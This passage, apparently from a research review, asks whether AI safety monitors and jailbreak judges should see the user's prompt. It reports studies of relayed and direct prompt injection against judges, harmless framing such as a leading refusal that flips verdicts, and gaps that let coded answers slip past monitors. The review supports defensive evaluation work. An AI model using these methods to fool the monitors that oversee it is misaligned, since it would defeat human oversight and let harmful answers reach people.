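The biggest problem with the comparison is that it tests both judges with the same kind of attack. An attacker who knows that the judge reads the prompt can address it directly instead of relaying an injection. In the main results, direct attacks on judges that saw both texts succeeded up to 49% of the time against Vicuna and 37% against Llama-2. If the attacker picks the better route against each judge, hiding the prompt raises the success rate from 49% to 67% for Vicuna but lowers it from 37% to 21% for Llama-2. The best direct attack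 on GPT-4 succeeded 10% of the time, and Brown and colleagues didn't report a relayed injection against it.

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a better measure of harm. They studied only requests for help making a bomb, and human judges decided whether each answer gave dangerous detail beyond what Wikipedia contains. For each classifier, they lowered the threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak they had found, then measured what share of ordinary requests it would refuse. They counted a classifier as broken if that share exceeded 5%.

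All five existing classifiers tested failed against relayed injection. To stop the attack, two versions of Llama Guard 2, which read both the prompt and the answer, would have had to refuse 37% and 38% of ordinary requests. Three classifiers that read only the answer would have had to refuse 31%, 65% and 100%. The last was GPT-4o with written instructions, which had resisted every other attack tried on it. The paper concludes that greater capability had created a new weakness.

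They also built a classifier that read both texts. It marked off the material under review with random tags, altered its formatting so that it could not pass for instructions, and worked through a fixed checklist. Any departure from the expected output format counted as a flag. Relayed injection did not break the classifier, and it refused only 0.12% of ordinary requests. However, one of 321 known jailbreaks got past it every time, and it had no threshold that could be lowered to catch that one. These results contrast sharply with the GPT-4o classifier's, but the two classifiers differed both in what they read and in how well they were protected, so the difference can't all be attributed to seeing the prompt.

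### Harmless wording that changes the verdict

Text in the answer can mislead a judge without containing any instruction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. Every judge received the harmful request along with the answer. Three were small general-purpose language models with written instructions, and the fourth was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained for this task.

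| Judge | Share of flags that were correct | Share of harmful answers caught | Correct flags lost after harmless framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 100% |

For the last column, Gao added harmless framing to answers that the judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The column counts a flag as lost if any of four kinds of framing made the judge pass the answer. Adding a one-sentence refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the language models' verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. The figures for the Qwen models rest on only 47 and 16 flagged answers. Gao also did not tune the instructions, so a better prompt or a larger model might do much better. The HarmBench classifier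 resisted the framing, but text optimised against its published weights changed its verdict on 21 of 30 answers.

Training data may be one reason refusal wording sways judges. According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), WildGuard's dataset contains no answers labelled as both a refusal and harmful, and in another training set such answers make up 0.26% of the examples with harmful prompts. A guard model trained on these data can score well by treating "I can't help with that" as proof of safety. The language models among Gao's judges made this mistake even though they could see that the request was harmful, so showing a judge the prompt is not enough to prevent it.

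### Adding documents to what the judge reads

A judge may receive much more than the user's request. Many AI systems look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the verdicts of guard models.

They gathered 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and added five Wikipedia passages to each. Eight language models answered these longer prompts, producing 54,179 answers. Five guard models (Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models with guard instructions) then judged each answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and the passages. The answer was the same both times. She and colleagues measured the difference with the flip rate:

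flip rate = number of items on which the verdict changes ÷ number of all items

The flip rate needs no human labels, since it measures only whether verdicts are stable. It averaged 8.4% for the answers and ranged from 5% to 15% depending on the guard. (Gao uses the same term for something narrower, the share of correct flags that a judge gives up.)

She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had changed for the worse. If those 150 are typical, the passages made about 5.4% of all verdicts wrong and corrected about 3.0%, a net loss of 2.4 percentage points. The share of changes for the worse differed widely between guards. It was a third for Llama Guard 3 and four fifths for Llama Guard 4. Random disturbance would also produce some net loss, because a guard that is usually right has more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix.

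In a combined sample of 200 changed verdicts, including 50 on answers to harmless queries, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe and the rest from unsafe to safe. The documents therefore did not simply make the guards more lenient on average, and adjusting a threshold could not undo both kinds of change at once.

The length of the added text mattered little. gpt-oss-20b's flip rate rose only from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones lowered the flip rate by between 1.4 and 2.6 points for four of the guards, perhaps because unrelated text is easier to ignore. Telling the guards to disregard the passages lowered the rate for all five, and letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its rate by about 1.5 points, but neither eliminated the flips.

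The guards could read the user's query in both conditions, so this experiment doesn't test whether to hide the prompt. The query often affects whether the answer is harmful, but a Wikipedia passage rarely does. The result is more relevant to showing a guard only part of the prompt. Keeping the user's words and removing retrieved documents may make verdicts steadier with little loss of information, if the documents are as harmless as these were.

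### The request the judge receives

A jailbreak often disguises a harmful request as some other task. In these studies, a judge given "the prompt" may therefore see either the disguised version that the AI system received or the plain request that the researcher started from. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of attacks and defences, found that this choice can determine the result.

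They saved about 400 answers that the model Qwen3-8B had given to one such attack, with four different assistant models preparing the disguises. The HarmBench classifier judged every answer twice, once with each version of the request. A different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the answers alone. The table gives the share of answers that each judge called harmful:

| Model that prepared the disguise | Classifier with the disguised prompt | Classifier with the plain request | GPT-4.1 mini with the answer only |
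|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The first two columns of percentages are a controlled comparison because they use the same classifier on the same answers. They differ by 71 to 87 points. Hong and colleagues suggest that a classifier that reads the disguised prompt may rate an answer as harmful because the prompt is menacing, while one that reads the plain request may miss a harmful answer because it addresses the disguised task. They had no human labels for these answers, so their data can't show which figure is closest to the truth. For their main results, they used the judge that reads only the answer, so that the attack prompt could not influence the count.

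A deployed monitor never receives the plain request, because only the researcher has it. Gao's judges were given the harmful behaviour in plain form, so their accuracy may be a poor guide to how they would do with the prompts attackers actually send.

Some benchmarks define harm in a way that requires the prompt. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it contains something unsafe that is relevant to the request and useful for achieving its goal. It pairs each harmful request with four harmful answers and eight others: three safe ones, three that answer a different harmful request, and two useless ones, such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it. A judge scored high by rating the four harmful answers above the other eight.

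Judges that could read the request often made little use of it. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.27 and WildGuard 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, at telling harmful answers from irrelevant ones. GPT-4o scored between 0.43 and 0.86, depending on which of four published sets of instructions it followed. Under one set, GPT-4o was supposed to treat empty affirmations as safe, but it gave them an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. A judge that saw only the answer might make the same mistake, since an empty affirmation usually repeats the topic of the request.

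When Yang and colleagues rewrote these instructions around their three criteria, the overall score rose from 0.73 to 0.79. A small model they trained on 300 examples reached 0.90, so judges can learn to use the request better than most do now.

These scores are more useful for choosing a judge to score jailbreak experiments than for choosing a monitor. If a user asks for one dangerous thing and receives working instructions for another, Yang and colleagues would count the jailbreak as a failure. An operator would still want to block the answer, and a monitor could catch it by reading the answer alone.

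### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

Two defences from 2024 were designed to recover some of the benefit of the prompt without showing the judge the user's words. In backtranslation, a language model reads the answer and guesses what prompt could have produced it. The AI system then receives the guessed prompt, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal too. Because the guess is based on the answer, it tends to state plainly what a jailbreak had disguised. AutoDefense gives the answer to several language-model agents, which analyse the intention behind it, infer possible prompts and reach a verdict.

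A reconstructed prompt contains no information about the user that wasn't already in the answer. For the translated leaflet, backtranslation would probably produce a request for racist propaganda, whether the real user was the history teacher or the street campaigner. In terms of the error inequality, reconstruction can reduce the mistakes a real judge makes in using the answer, but it can't reduce the lowest error possible for a judge without the prompt.

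Hong and colleagues tested nine defences, including backtranslation. On six commercial models, backtranslation cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 26.5% to 4.6%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 78.5 percentage points, from 89% to about 11%. On five smaller open models, attack success fell from 37.9% to 10.3%, and accuracy dropped by 58.7 points.

Most of the lost accuracy must have come from wrong or missing answers, because refusals on the same questions rose by only about 5 points on the commercial models. That would happen if users received an answer to the guessed prompt instead of their own, since nobody can reconstruct an exam question from an answer that is just the letter B. In the original design, users keep the first answer unless the AI system refuses the guessed prompt, so the loss may come mainly from the version that Hong and colleagues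 ran. Their result is strong evidence against replacing the user's question, but weaker evidence against using a guessed prompt only to decide whether to withhold the first answer.

Researchers still use backtranslation, at least as a method for comparison. The guard models described earlier take the real prompt as input, which requires less compute than guessing it and gives the judge information that no guess can supply.

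### What a fairer test would need

A better version of Brown and colleagues' experiment would use a current judge and labels from people who had read the whole exchange. The judge would score the same answers with and without the prompt, and the two conditions would be compared at the same false positive rate. The attacker would have equal time to prepare for each condition and could use any available route of attack.

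The test would need many more harmless exchanges. A judge that flags none of 100 could still have a false positive rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Cunningham and colleagues matched their classifiers at a rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a judge's rate is below that, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless exchanges with no flags.

The choice of answers matters just as much. AdvBench consists of obviously harmful requests, and an answer that fulfils one would usually be harmful after almost any prompt. An ideal judge would gain little from seeing the prompt alongside such an answer, so the experiment mostly measures how far the prompt distracts or warns a real judge. A set of harmless requests about motor oil and ukuleles has the same limitation. To measure the information lost by hiding the prompt, a test has to include identical or nearly identical answers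 that are harmful after one prompt and harmless after another.

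## Moderation studies of text judged without its context

Content moderators have long dealt with texts whose meaning depends on what came before. "Great argument!" can be praise or mockery, depending on the comment above it. Yet most software for detecting abuse classifies a reply without its parent, the comment it replies to. Researchers have spent years measuring the effect of leaving out the parent, and their results are the longest record of how well people and classifiers judge a text on its own.

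A parent comment and its reply resemble a prompt and an answer, because the first text can settle what the second one means. But an attacker writes the prompt, while somebody else usually writes the parent comment and isn't trying to mislead a moderator. The comment studies therefore measure the effect of lost information and reveal almost nothing about injection. The harm also differs, because an insult hurts the person who reads it, while a chatbot's answer is often dangerous because of what the user later does with it. Comments are also much shorter than most chatbot answers and contain fewer clues to their meaning, so these studies may overstate what a monitor loses without the prompt.

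### How context changes people's labels

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone. Another group also saw the comment it replied to and the title of the discussion. Three people from each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of the discussion. The two groups' overall labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic, and the group that didn't see it labeled the other four toxic.

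| | Toxic in context | Not toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when seen alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic when seen alone | 9 | 230 |

A change of 5% is large here because only about 5% of the comments were toxic. A monitor that exactly reproduced the judgments of the people who saw only the comment would miss 9 of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, and 4 of its 11 flags would be wrong.

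These error rates are probably too high. Two groups of three people would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing, and the experiment didn't measure how often. But a larger experiment in the same paper gave a similar result. Crowd workers labelled 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with context, and found 59 toxic comments in the first set and 151 in the second. If the two sets were alike and the workers equally strict, people who saw only the comment missed at least 61% of the toxic ones.

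A year later, members of the same team re-labelled 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites. The original raters had seen each post alone, and five new raters saw it with its parent. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports that 5.3% of the yes-or-no labels changed, almost the same share as in the earlier study. With the parent shown, the share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. One post that looks milder with its parent is "Keep the hell out", which answers a question about the title of a film.

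Xenos and colleagues describe this fall as consistent with the team's 2020 results, but in both 2020 experiments the share of toxic comments rose with context, from 4.4% to 6.4% and from 0.6% to 1.5%.

A change of raters may explain part of the disagreement. The news comments were re-rated by a different group, selected by the researchers for accuracy, so the comparison mixes the effect of showing the parent comment with the effect of changing raters. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, matched 9,903 of these posts to their original threads and found that the first raters had called 7.2% of them toxic and the new raters only 1.2%. This sixfold drop seems too large for the parent comment alone to explain. The 6-point difference is slightly larger than the 5.3% of labels that Xenos and colleagues say changed, probably because the two analyses treat tied votes differently.

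Menini and colleagues had the same pool of annotators judge about 8,000 tweets twice, three months apart. They saw each tweet first by itself and then with up to five earlier tweets. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-analysed the results in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*. About 12% of the labels changed, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. The number of tweets labelled toxic halved.

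One member of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. In 55% of cases, the context was necessary. In another 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds that the right reader could have avoided without context. The remaining 14% were unclear with or without context. Context therefore accounted for changes to roughly 7% of all labels.

The direction of change seems to depend mostly on how many texts look toxic to begin with. In the sample of 250 Wikipedia comments, context removed 4 of the 11 toxic labels and added one to 9 of the other 239 comments. Toxic labels were therefore much less stable than non-toxic ones, but the total still rose because Wikipedia editors are fairly polite and there were few toxic labels to remove. At least 11% of the tweets looked toxic when seen alone, so there were many more toxic labels to remove. Many of these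 tweets contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anybody. For example, one user cursed snakes and cheered on mongooses in reply to news that a missing man had been found inside a python.

For a monitor, both kinds of change matter more than the net direction, because raising the threshold so that it flags less harmless swearing also lets more sarcastic insults through.

### Classifiers gained little from the same context

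Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no reliable improvement when toxicity classifiers could read the parent comment. They measured how often a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, where guessing scores 50%. Perspective, the Google service described earlier, scored 79.3% on the comment alone and 81.9% when the researchers put the parent in front of it. Each figure had a standard error of almost 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Versions of the language model BERT that read the parent scored slightly lower than the version that didn't when trained on labels from people who had seen only the comment, and slightly higher when trained on labels from people who had seen the context. But each test set contained only about 30 toxic comments, too few to detect a modest gain.

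Later results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews three studies in which usernames, article titles or earlier comments raised F1 scores by 2 to 6 points, and others in which context made no difference or made detection worse.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues suspected that the usual method was to blame. Most researchers simply joined the context and the comment into one text. The team built three classifiers that processed the context separately, and compared them with one that saw only the comment. These are some of the F1 scores:

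| Test set | Comment only | Context joined to comment | Best of the three new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.765 |
| Tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Tweets whose label changed with context | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Reddit | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Toxic Reddit comments that needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

Joining the texts usually made the classifier worse, partly because long conversations exceeded its maximum length and it lost some of the text. The new designs did slightly better than the comment alone, though the last column flatters them by taking whichever design did best on each set. (The paper's discussion gives much larger gains on the tweets, which its own results don't support.)

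The bottom row shows the clearest benefit from context. It contains only toxic comments for which the labellers had said that context was necessary. Since no flag in this set can be wrong, we can calculate from the F1 scores that the classifiers caught 39% of the comments without context and 52% with it. Some of that gain could come from the classifiers flagging more comments of every kind when given context, which we can't check without harmless comments in the set. Context helped only a little on the chatbot conversations, which are the closest match to AI monitoring. In these, crowd workers had deliberately provoked the chatbots, and the classifiers judged the turns of both sides.

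Classifiers can learn to rely on context, but this can make them worse at ordinary cases. When Anuchitanukul and colleagues trained a classifier only on artificial examples in which context decided the label, its score on the tweets whose label had changed rose from 0.220 to 0.449, but its score on all the tweets fell from 0.413 to 0.237.

Newer and larger models haven't solved the problem. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments, with and without the parent comment. The best model's average F1 score was 82.0% with the parent and 81.6% without it. Adding the parent improved three models slightly and lowered the fourth's score by 2 points. It made three of the four worse at detecting hateful comments.

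The models also had to decide whether a reply agreed with its parent. This task depends on the parent by definition, yet the best model's F1 score was 0.71 when it saw only the reply and 0.72 when it saw both. Replies often reveal their stance ("no, that's wrong"), which is why the model could score 0.71 without the parent. But because seeing the parent added only 0.01, these models seem to have barely used it, even when the question was about it. A small gain from context is therefore weak evidence that the context contained little information.

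In Yue's experiment, a current language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled 1.25 million news comments with and without their parent comments. Without the parent, Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those that contained four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

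People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are answering each other. Haiku's false positives rose with depth as a result, and it wrongly found that conversations become more toxic as they go on. The error grew when Haiku saw the parent comment, although this context could have helped it recognise "you" as a normal part of replying. Among replies, Haiku's estimate of how much toxicity rises with each level of depth exceeded the human figure by 1.29 percentage points without the parent and 1.59 with it. Human raters who saw the parent found no rise.

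Haiku didn't show this bias in conversations with chatbots, so monitors of AI systems may not share it. But the result shows that a capable model can read the relevant context and still not use it as people do. In terms of the earlier inequality, seeing the parent lowers the error of an ideal monitor but can raise a real monitor's own error by at least as much.

Since context rarely changes how a post is judged, another option is to look it up only when it's likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent comment reduced Perspective's error only on posts whose scores differed noticeably between raters who saw the parent and raters who didn't. They then trained a model to predict, from the post alone, how much seeing the parent would change its score. Of the 250 posts the model ranked as most sensitive to context, 39.6% were sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random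 posts.

An AI monitor could work the same way, reading the answer first and the prompt only if the answer seemed ambiguous. Most verdicts would then be safe from injections in the prompt. However, an attacker could still try to get an ambiguous answer so that the monitor would read the prompt, and if a coded answer looked innocent, the monitor would never read the prompt at all.

### Harmful prompts with harmless answers

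A monitor that sees the prompt can also give it too much weight. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) measured how closely the severity of an answer follows the severity of its prompt. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts involving hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm at various levels of severity, along with harmless ones. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with content filters switched off. People then rated every prompt and answer separately on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high).

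The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the equal pairs consisted of a harmless prompt and a harmless answer. Among the 854 harmful prompts, 763 got a milder answer. Counting anything above 0 as harmful gives these totals:

| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 109 | 745 |
| Harmless prompt | 32 | 364 |

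A monitor that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 109 of the 141 harmful answers, or 77%. But it would also flag 745 of the 1,109 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 67%, and only about one flag in eight would be correct. A reasonable monitor would also read the answer, but the more weight it gives an alarming prompt, the closer it gets to these figures. Some of the judge models in the previous section gave the prompt too much weight when they flagged plain refusals.

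The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and level of severity and made two thirds of them harmful by design, so the 67% isn't an estimate for everyday traffic, where far fewer prompts are harmful. More generally, current chatbots usually answer harmful prompts harmlessly. When Hu and colleagues gave 600 public prompts to six models and used GPT-5 as the rater, 87% of the answers to harmful prompts were milder than the prompt.

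Harmful prompts predict harmful chatbot answers less strongly than toxic online comments predict toxic replies, because developers train chatbots not to answer harmful prompts with harmful text. On the news sites that Yue studied, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. In Microsoft's data, an answer to a harmful prompt was only about 1.6 times as likely to be harmful as an answer to a harmless one.

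The prompt was more useful for finding the worst answers. All seven answers with the highest harm rating followed harmful prompts. Of the 32 harmful answers to harmless prompts, 29 had the lowest harmful rating and three had the middle one.

Some of those ratings also show how hard it is to judge an answer by severity alone. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The chatbot explained how it crushed people's fingers, and the raters gave the answer a 2 for violence, though most history teachers would see nothing wrong with it. The raters scored prompts and answers separately, so their labels measure how severe a text is, which isn't always the same as whether the exchange does harm.

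### Quoting hateful words in order to oppose them

The thumbscrew answer describes violence without encouraging it. Moderators have a similar problem with quotations, because a person can use a slur to insult somebody or mention it to explain why it's offensive.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on counterspeech, which is writing that opposes hateful or false claims. Counterspeech often repeats the claim it opposes. One reply in their data repeats the charge that Jews are greedy, traces it to medieval stereotypes and says it has nothing to do with the facts. The researchers took pairs of hateful posts and expert-written replies and had a classifier label each text separately as hate speech or not.

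| Classifier | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective (insult) | 4.4% | 61.1% |

The HateBERT model flagged 24% of the counterspeech and 22% of the hate speech, so it couldn't tell them apart. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged counterspeech, but it missed most of the hate speech. GPT-4 flagged less counterspeech and more hate speech than most of the older tools, which a different threshold alone can't explain. The samples were small, and the margin of error on GPT-4's 8.9% was 5 percentage points.

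Gligorić and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on counterspeech against medical and other misinformation, and it wrongly labelled 10.2% of the replies as misinformation. In a separate test, they asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful claim. Across both topics, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech it had misclassified in this test, compared with 4.5% of the counterspeech it had classified correctly. This fits the idea that confusing use with mention causes the false positives, although some texts may just be harder to classify in both tests.

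Replies about vaccines, DNA and gene therapy were more likely to get a misinformation label, while strong words of disagreement such as "lies" and "fake" made that label less likely. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of counterspeech defending Jewish people and 1.2% of counterspeech defending women.

GPT-4 mistook counterspeech for hate speech more often when it contained quotation marks, the plainest sign that words are being mentioned rather than used. It flagged 28.6% of the counterspeech with quotation marks, compared with 7.2% of the rest. The percentages imply that the 28.6% was two of only seven texts, so the exact rate means little, but GPT-4 also made more errors on misinformation replies that contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe, so these replies contain the worst language and the classifier reacts to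 it.

Changing GPT-4's instructions reduced these errors. The new instructions included definitions of use and mention, a statement that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, some examples, and a request to reason step by step before answering. The share of counterspeech that GPT-4 flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share it flagged as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. It also caught slightly less real hate speech (77.6% instead of 80.0%) and real misinformation (89.6% instead of 92.0%). Adding only the instruction or only the examples gave smaller improvements.

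GPT-4 improved while still seeing only the reply. Counterspeech usually states its disapproval openly, but GPT-4 overlooked it under the first version of the instructions. Missing context therefore didn't cause most of these false positives, and an operator could prevent many of them without showing the monitor anything more. The experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors the classifiers would have avoided if they had seen the original hateful post, because they never saw the post and the reply together.

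More recent models make similar mistakes. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate the prompts and answers in the Microsoft collection, and compared the ratings with people's. GPT-5 caught 92% of the harmful content in prompts but only 48% in answers. Its false positive rate was 4% to 5% for both, but harmful answers were so rare that 77% of its flags on answers were wrong, compared with 18% on prompts.

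The researchers had two language models sort 329 errors in judging the answers by cause, with a third settling disagreements. Educational or explanatory framing accounted for 47%, and individual alarming words for another 44%. The answers had a median length of 221 tokens (words or parts of words), long enough to contain plenty of framing, while the social media replies in Dencker's study averaged 32. GPT-5 made errors even though the text it judged included that framing. Adding a few examples from the same collection to its instructions didn't solve the problem.

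Human raters may also misjudge text that mentions hateful claims without endorsing them. Hu and colleagues observe that the answers rated harmful for hate in their data tended to argue against a hateful claim. If so, some of those answers were counterspeech, and a monitor that correctly passed them would have been marked wrong.

The translated leaflet is harder to classify than these cases. It contains no disapproval, explanation or quotation marks for an output-only classifier to find, even with better instructions. Measuring how much a monitor loses without the prompt therefore requires separating texts like the leaflet from texts like counterspeech. Otherwise, errors that better instructions could fix would be attributed to the missing prompt.

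### The Goebbels quotations on Facebook

In October 2020, a Facebook user posted a quotation misattributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. According to the quotation, arguments should appeal to emotion instead of intellect, and truth matters less than tactics. The user added no comment. They later explained that they had meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency to a fascist regime, and their friends' comments under the post show that the friends understood this.

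Facebook removed the post, and the user said it also restricted their account. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), Facebook kept a list of dangerous individuals that included Goebbels. It treated any quotation attributed to someone on the list as support for that person, unless the user made a different intention explicit. Moderators applied this rule to the post alone and ignored the comments below it.

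Facebook's stated reason for the policy on dangerous individuals was to "prevent and disrupt real-world harm". The decision gives no separate reason for ignoring the comments. Possible reasons are that reading them takes time, that they keep changing, and that friends of a real Nazi sympathiser could post false reassurances to keep a quotation online. A designer who hides the prompt from a monitor has a similar worry, that the prompt could contain a false cover story.

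The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It found that the quotation didn't promote Nazi ideology, and that Facebook should have considered the friends' responses, the user's location and the post's timing during an election campaign. Ignoring this context had led to an "unnecessary and disproportionate restriction on expression". The Board also objected that Facebook hadn't told the public about the rule, so the user couldn't have known that a quotation needed an explanation.

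The Board did accept, however, that a company moderating content about dangerous organisations on a large scale may have to remove posts that lack enough context. But in this case the context was available, and the company had chosen not to look at it. The friends' comments were also better evidence than a user's claim in a prompt, because other people had written them before any dispute began.

Three years later, the Oversight Board considered four more posts with a Goebbels quotation, this time that a lie repeated often enough becomes the truth. Each user's caption compared Nazi propaganda to modern politics. Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed all four posts anyway, and restored them only after the Board asked about them. The Board's *Goebbels Quote* (2023) attributes the removals to Meta's failure to distinguish support for dangerous people from neutral discussion or criticism. Meta's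 *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) also acknowledges that the removals were errors.

The five cases illustrate two different failures. In 2020, a moderator who read only the post could not have known what the user meant. In 2023, Meta made the wrong decision even though the captions explained what the user meant. Five cases that a board chose to review can't show how common such errors are.

Facebook's rule made users responsible for explaining a quotation within the post. An AI system could do something similar by introducing the leaflet as a translation of Nazi-era propaganda, which would give an output-only classifier some of the context it can't get from the prompt. This would work only if the classifier took the introduction into account, which the human or automated moderators that removed the posts in 2023 did not do. An attacker could also ask the AI system to put the same introduction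 on a newly written leaflet, and a classifier that saw only the answer couldn't check whether an original existed.

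## Dual-use answers and the value of knowing who asks and why

A monitor can't tell from the translated leaflet who asked for it, and the same is true of most dual-use answers, such as explanations of how a virus spreads or how a software flaw works. Because a technical answer usually makes sense without its prompt, an output-only classifier can at least recognise that the subject is dangerous, but it can't tell whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist asked. Reading the prompt would settle that only if it contained evidence about the user that a liar couldn't supply.

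### Three kinds of context

Suppose a user lists four household cleaners and asks which ones not to mix. The AI system replies that the user should never combine the first with the third, because together they give off a toxic gas.

This answer can't be understood without the prompt, because only the list there shows that the first product is bleach and the third contains ammonia. The list is hard to fake, since a user who lies about the products learns nothing about the real ones. A monitor that reads both the prompt and the answer can also check that the answer fits the list.

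The user might add a purpose ("I have a toddler") or an identity ("I'm a school caretaker"). Both are easy to fake, because a user who makes them up gets an equally correct and useful answer. Neither should affect the verdict here, because manufacturers print the same warning on the bottle, the warning prevents accidents, and a poisoner would gain almost nothing from reading it again.

For more dangerous subjects, knowing who is asking and why would help a monitor a great deal if that information were reliable. The prompt is often less necessary for understanding the answer, because a complete laboratory protocol is clear on its own. But a short technical answer such as "Double the amount in step three" could be about bread or a nerve agent, and only the prompt shows which.

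### The case for judging the output

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that an AI system's safety should depend mainly on what its answer contains, because users can hide their intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter, so an attacker could get the details by finding the first wording.

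Their alternative is safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to help as much as it can without giving details that would make harm materially easier. For example, it may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not instructions for stealing one.

Training starts with examples in which a reasoning model has consulted the written safety policy. It then either answers in full, gives a limited high-level answer, or declines and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for each answer:

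reward = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however helpful it is. A fairly detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 scores 0.45, less than the 0.6 for a more careful answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Offering useful alternatives counts towards *h*, so a bare refusal scores low even though it is safe.

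Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers:

| Intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
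|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale | 10 points higher |

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. That comparison suggests that safe-completions improve safety mainly where intent is unclear. People who compared the two controlled versions without seeing OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

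On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version was more helpful. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on these prompts, and graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

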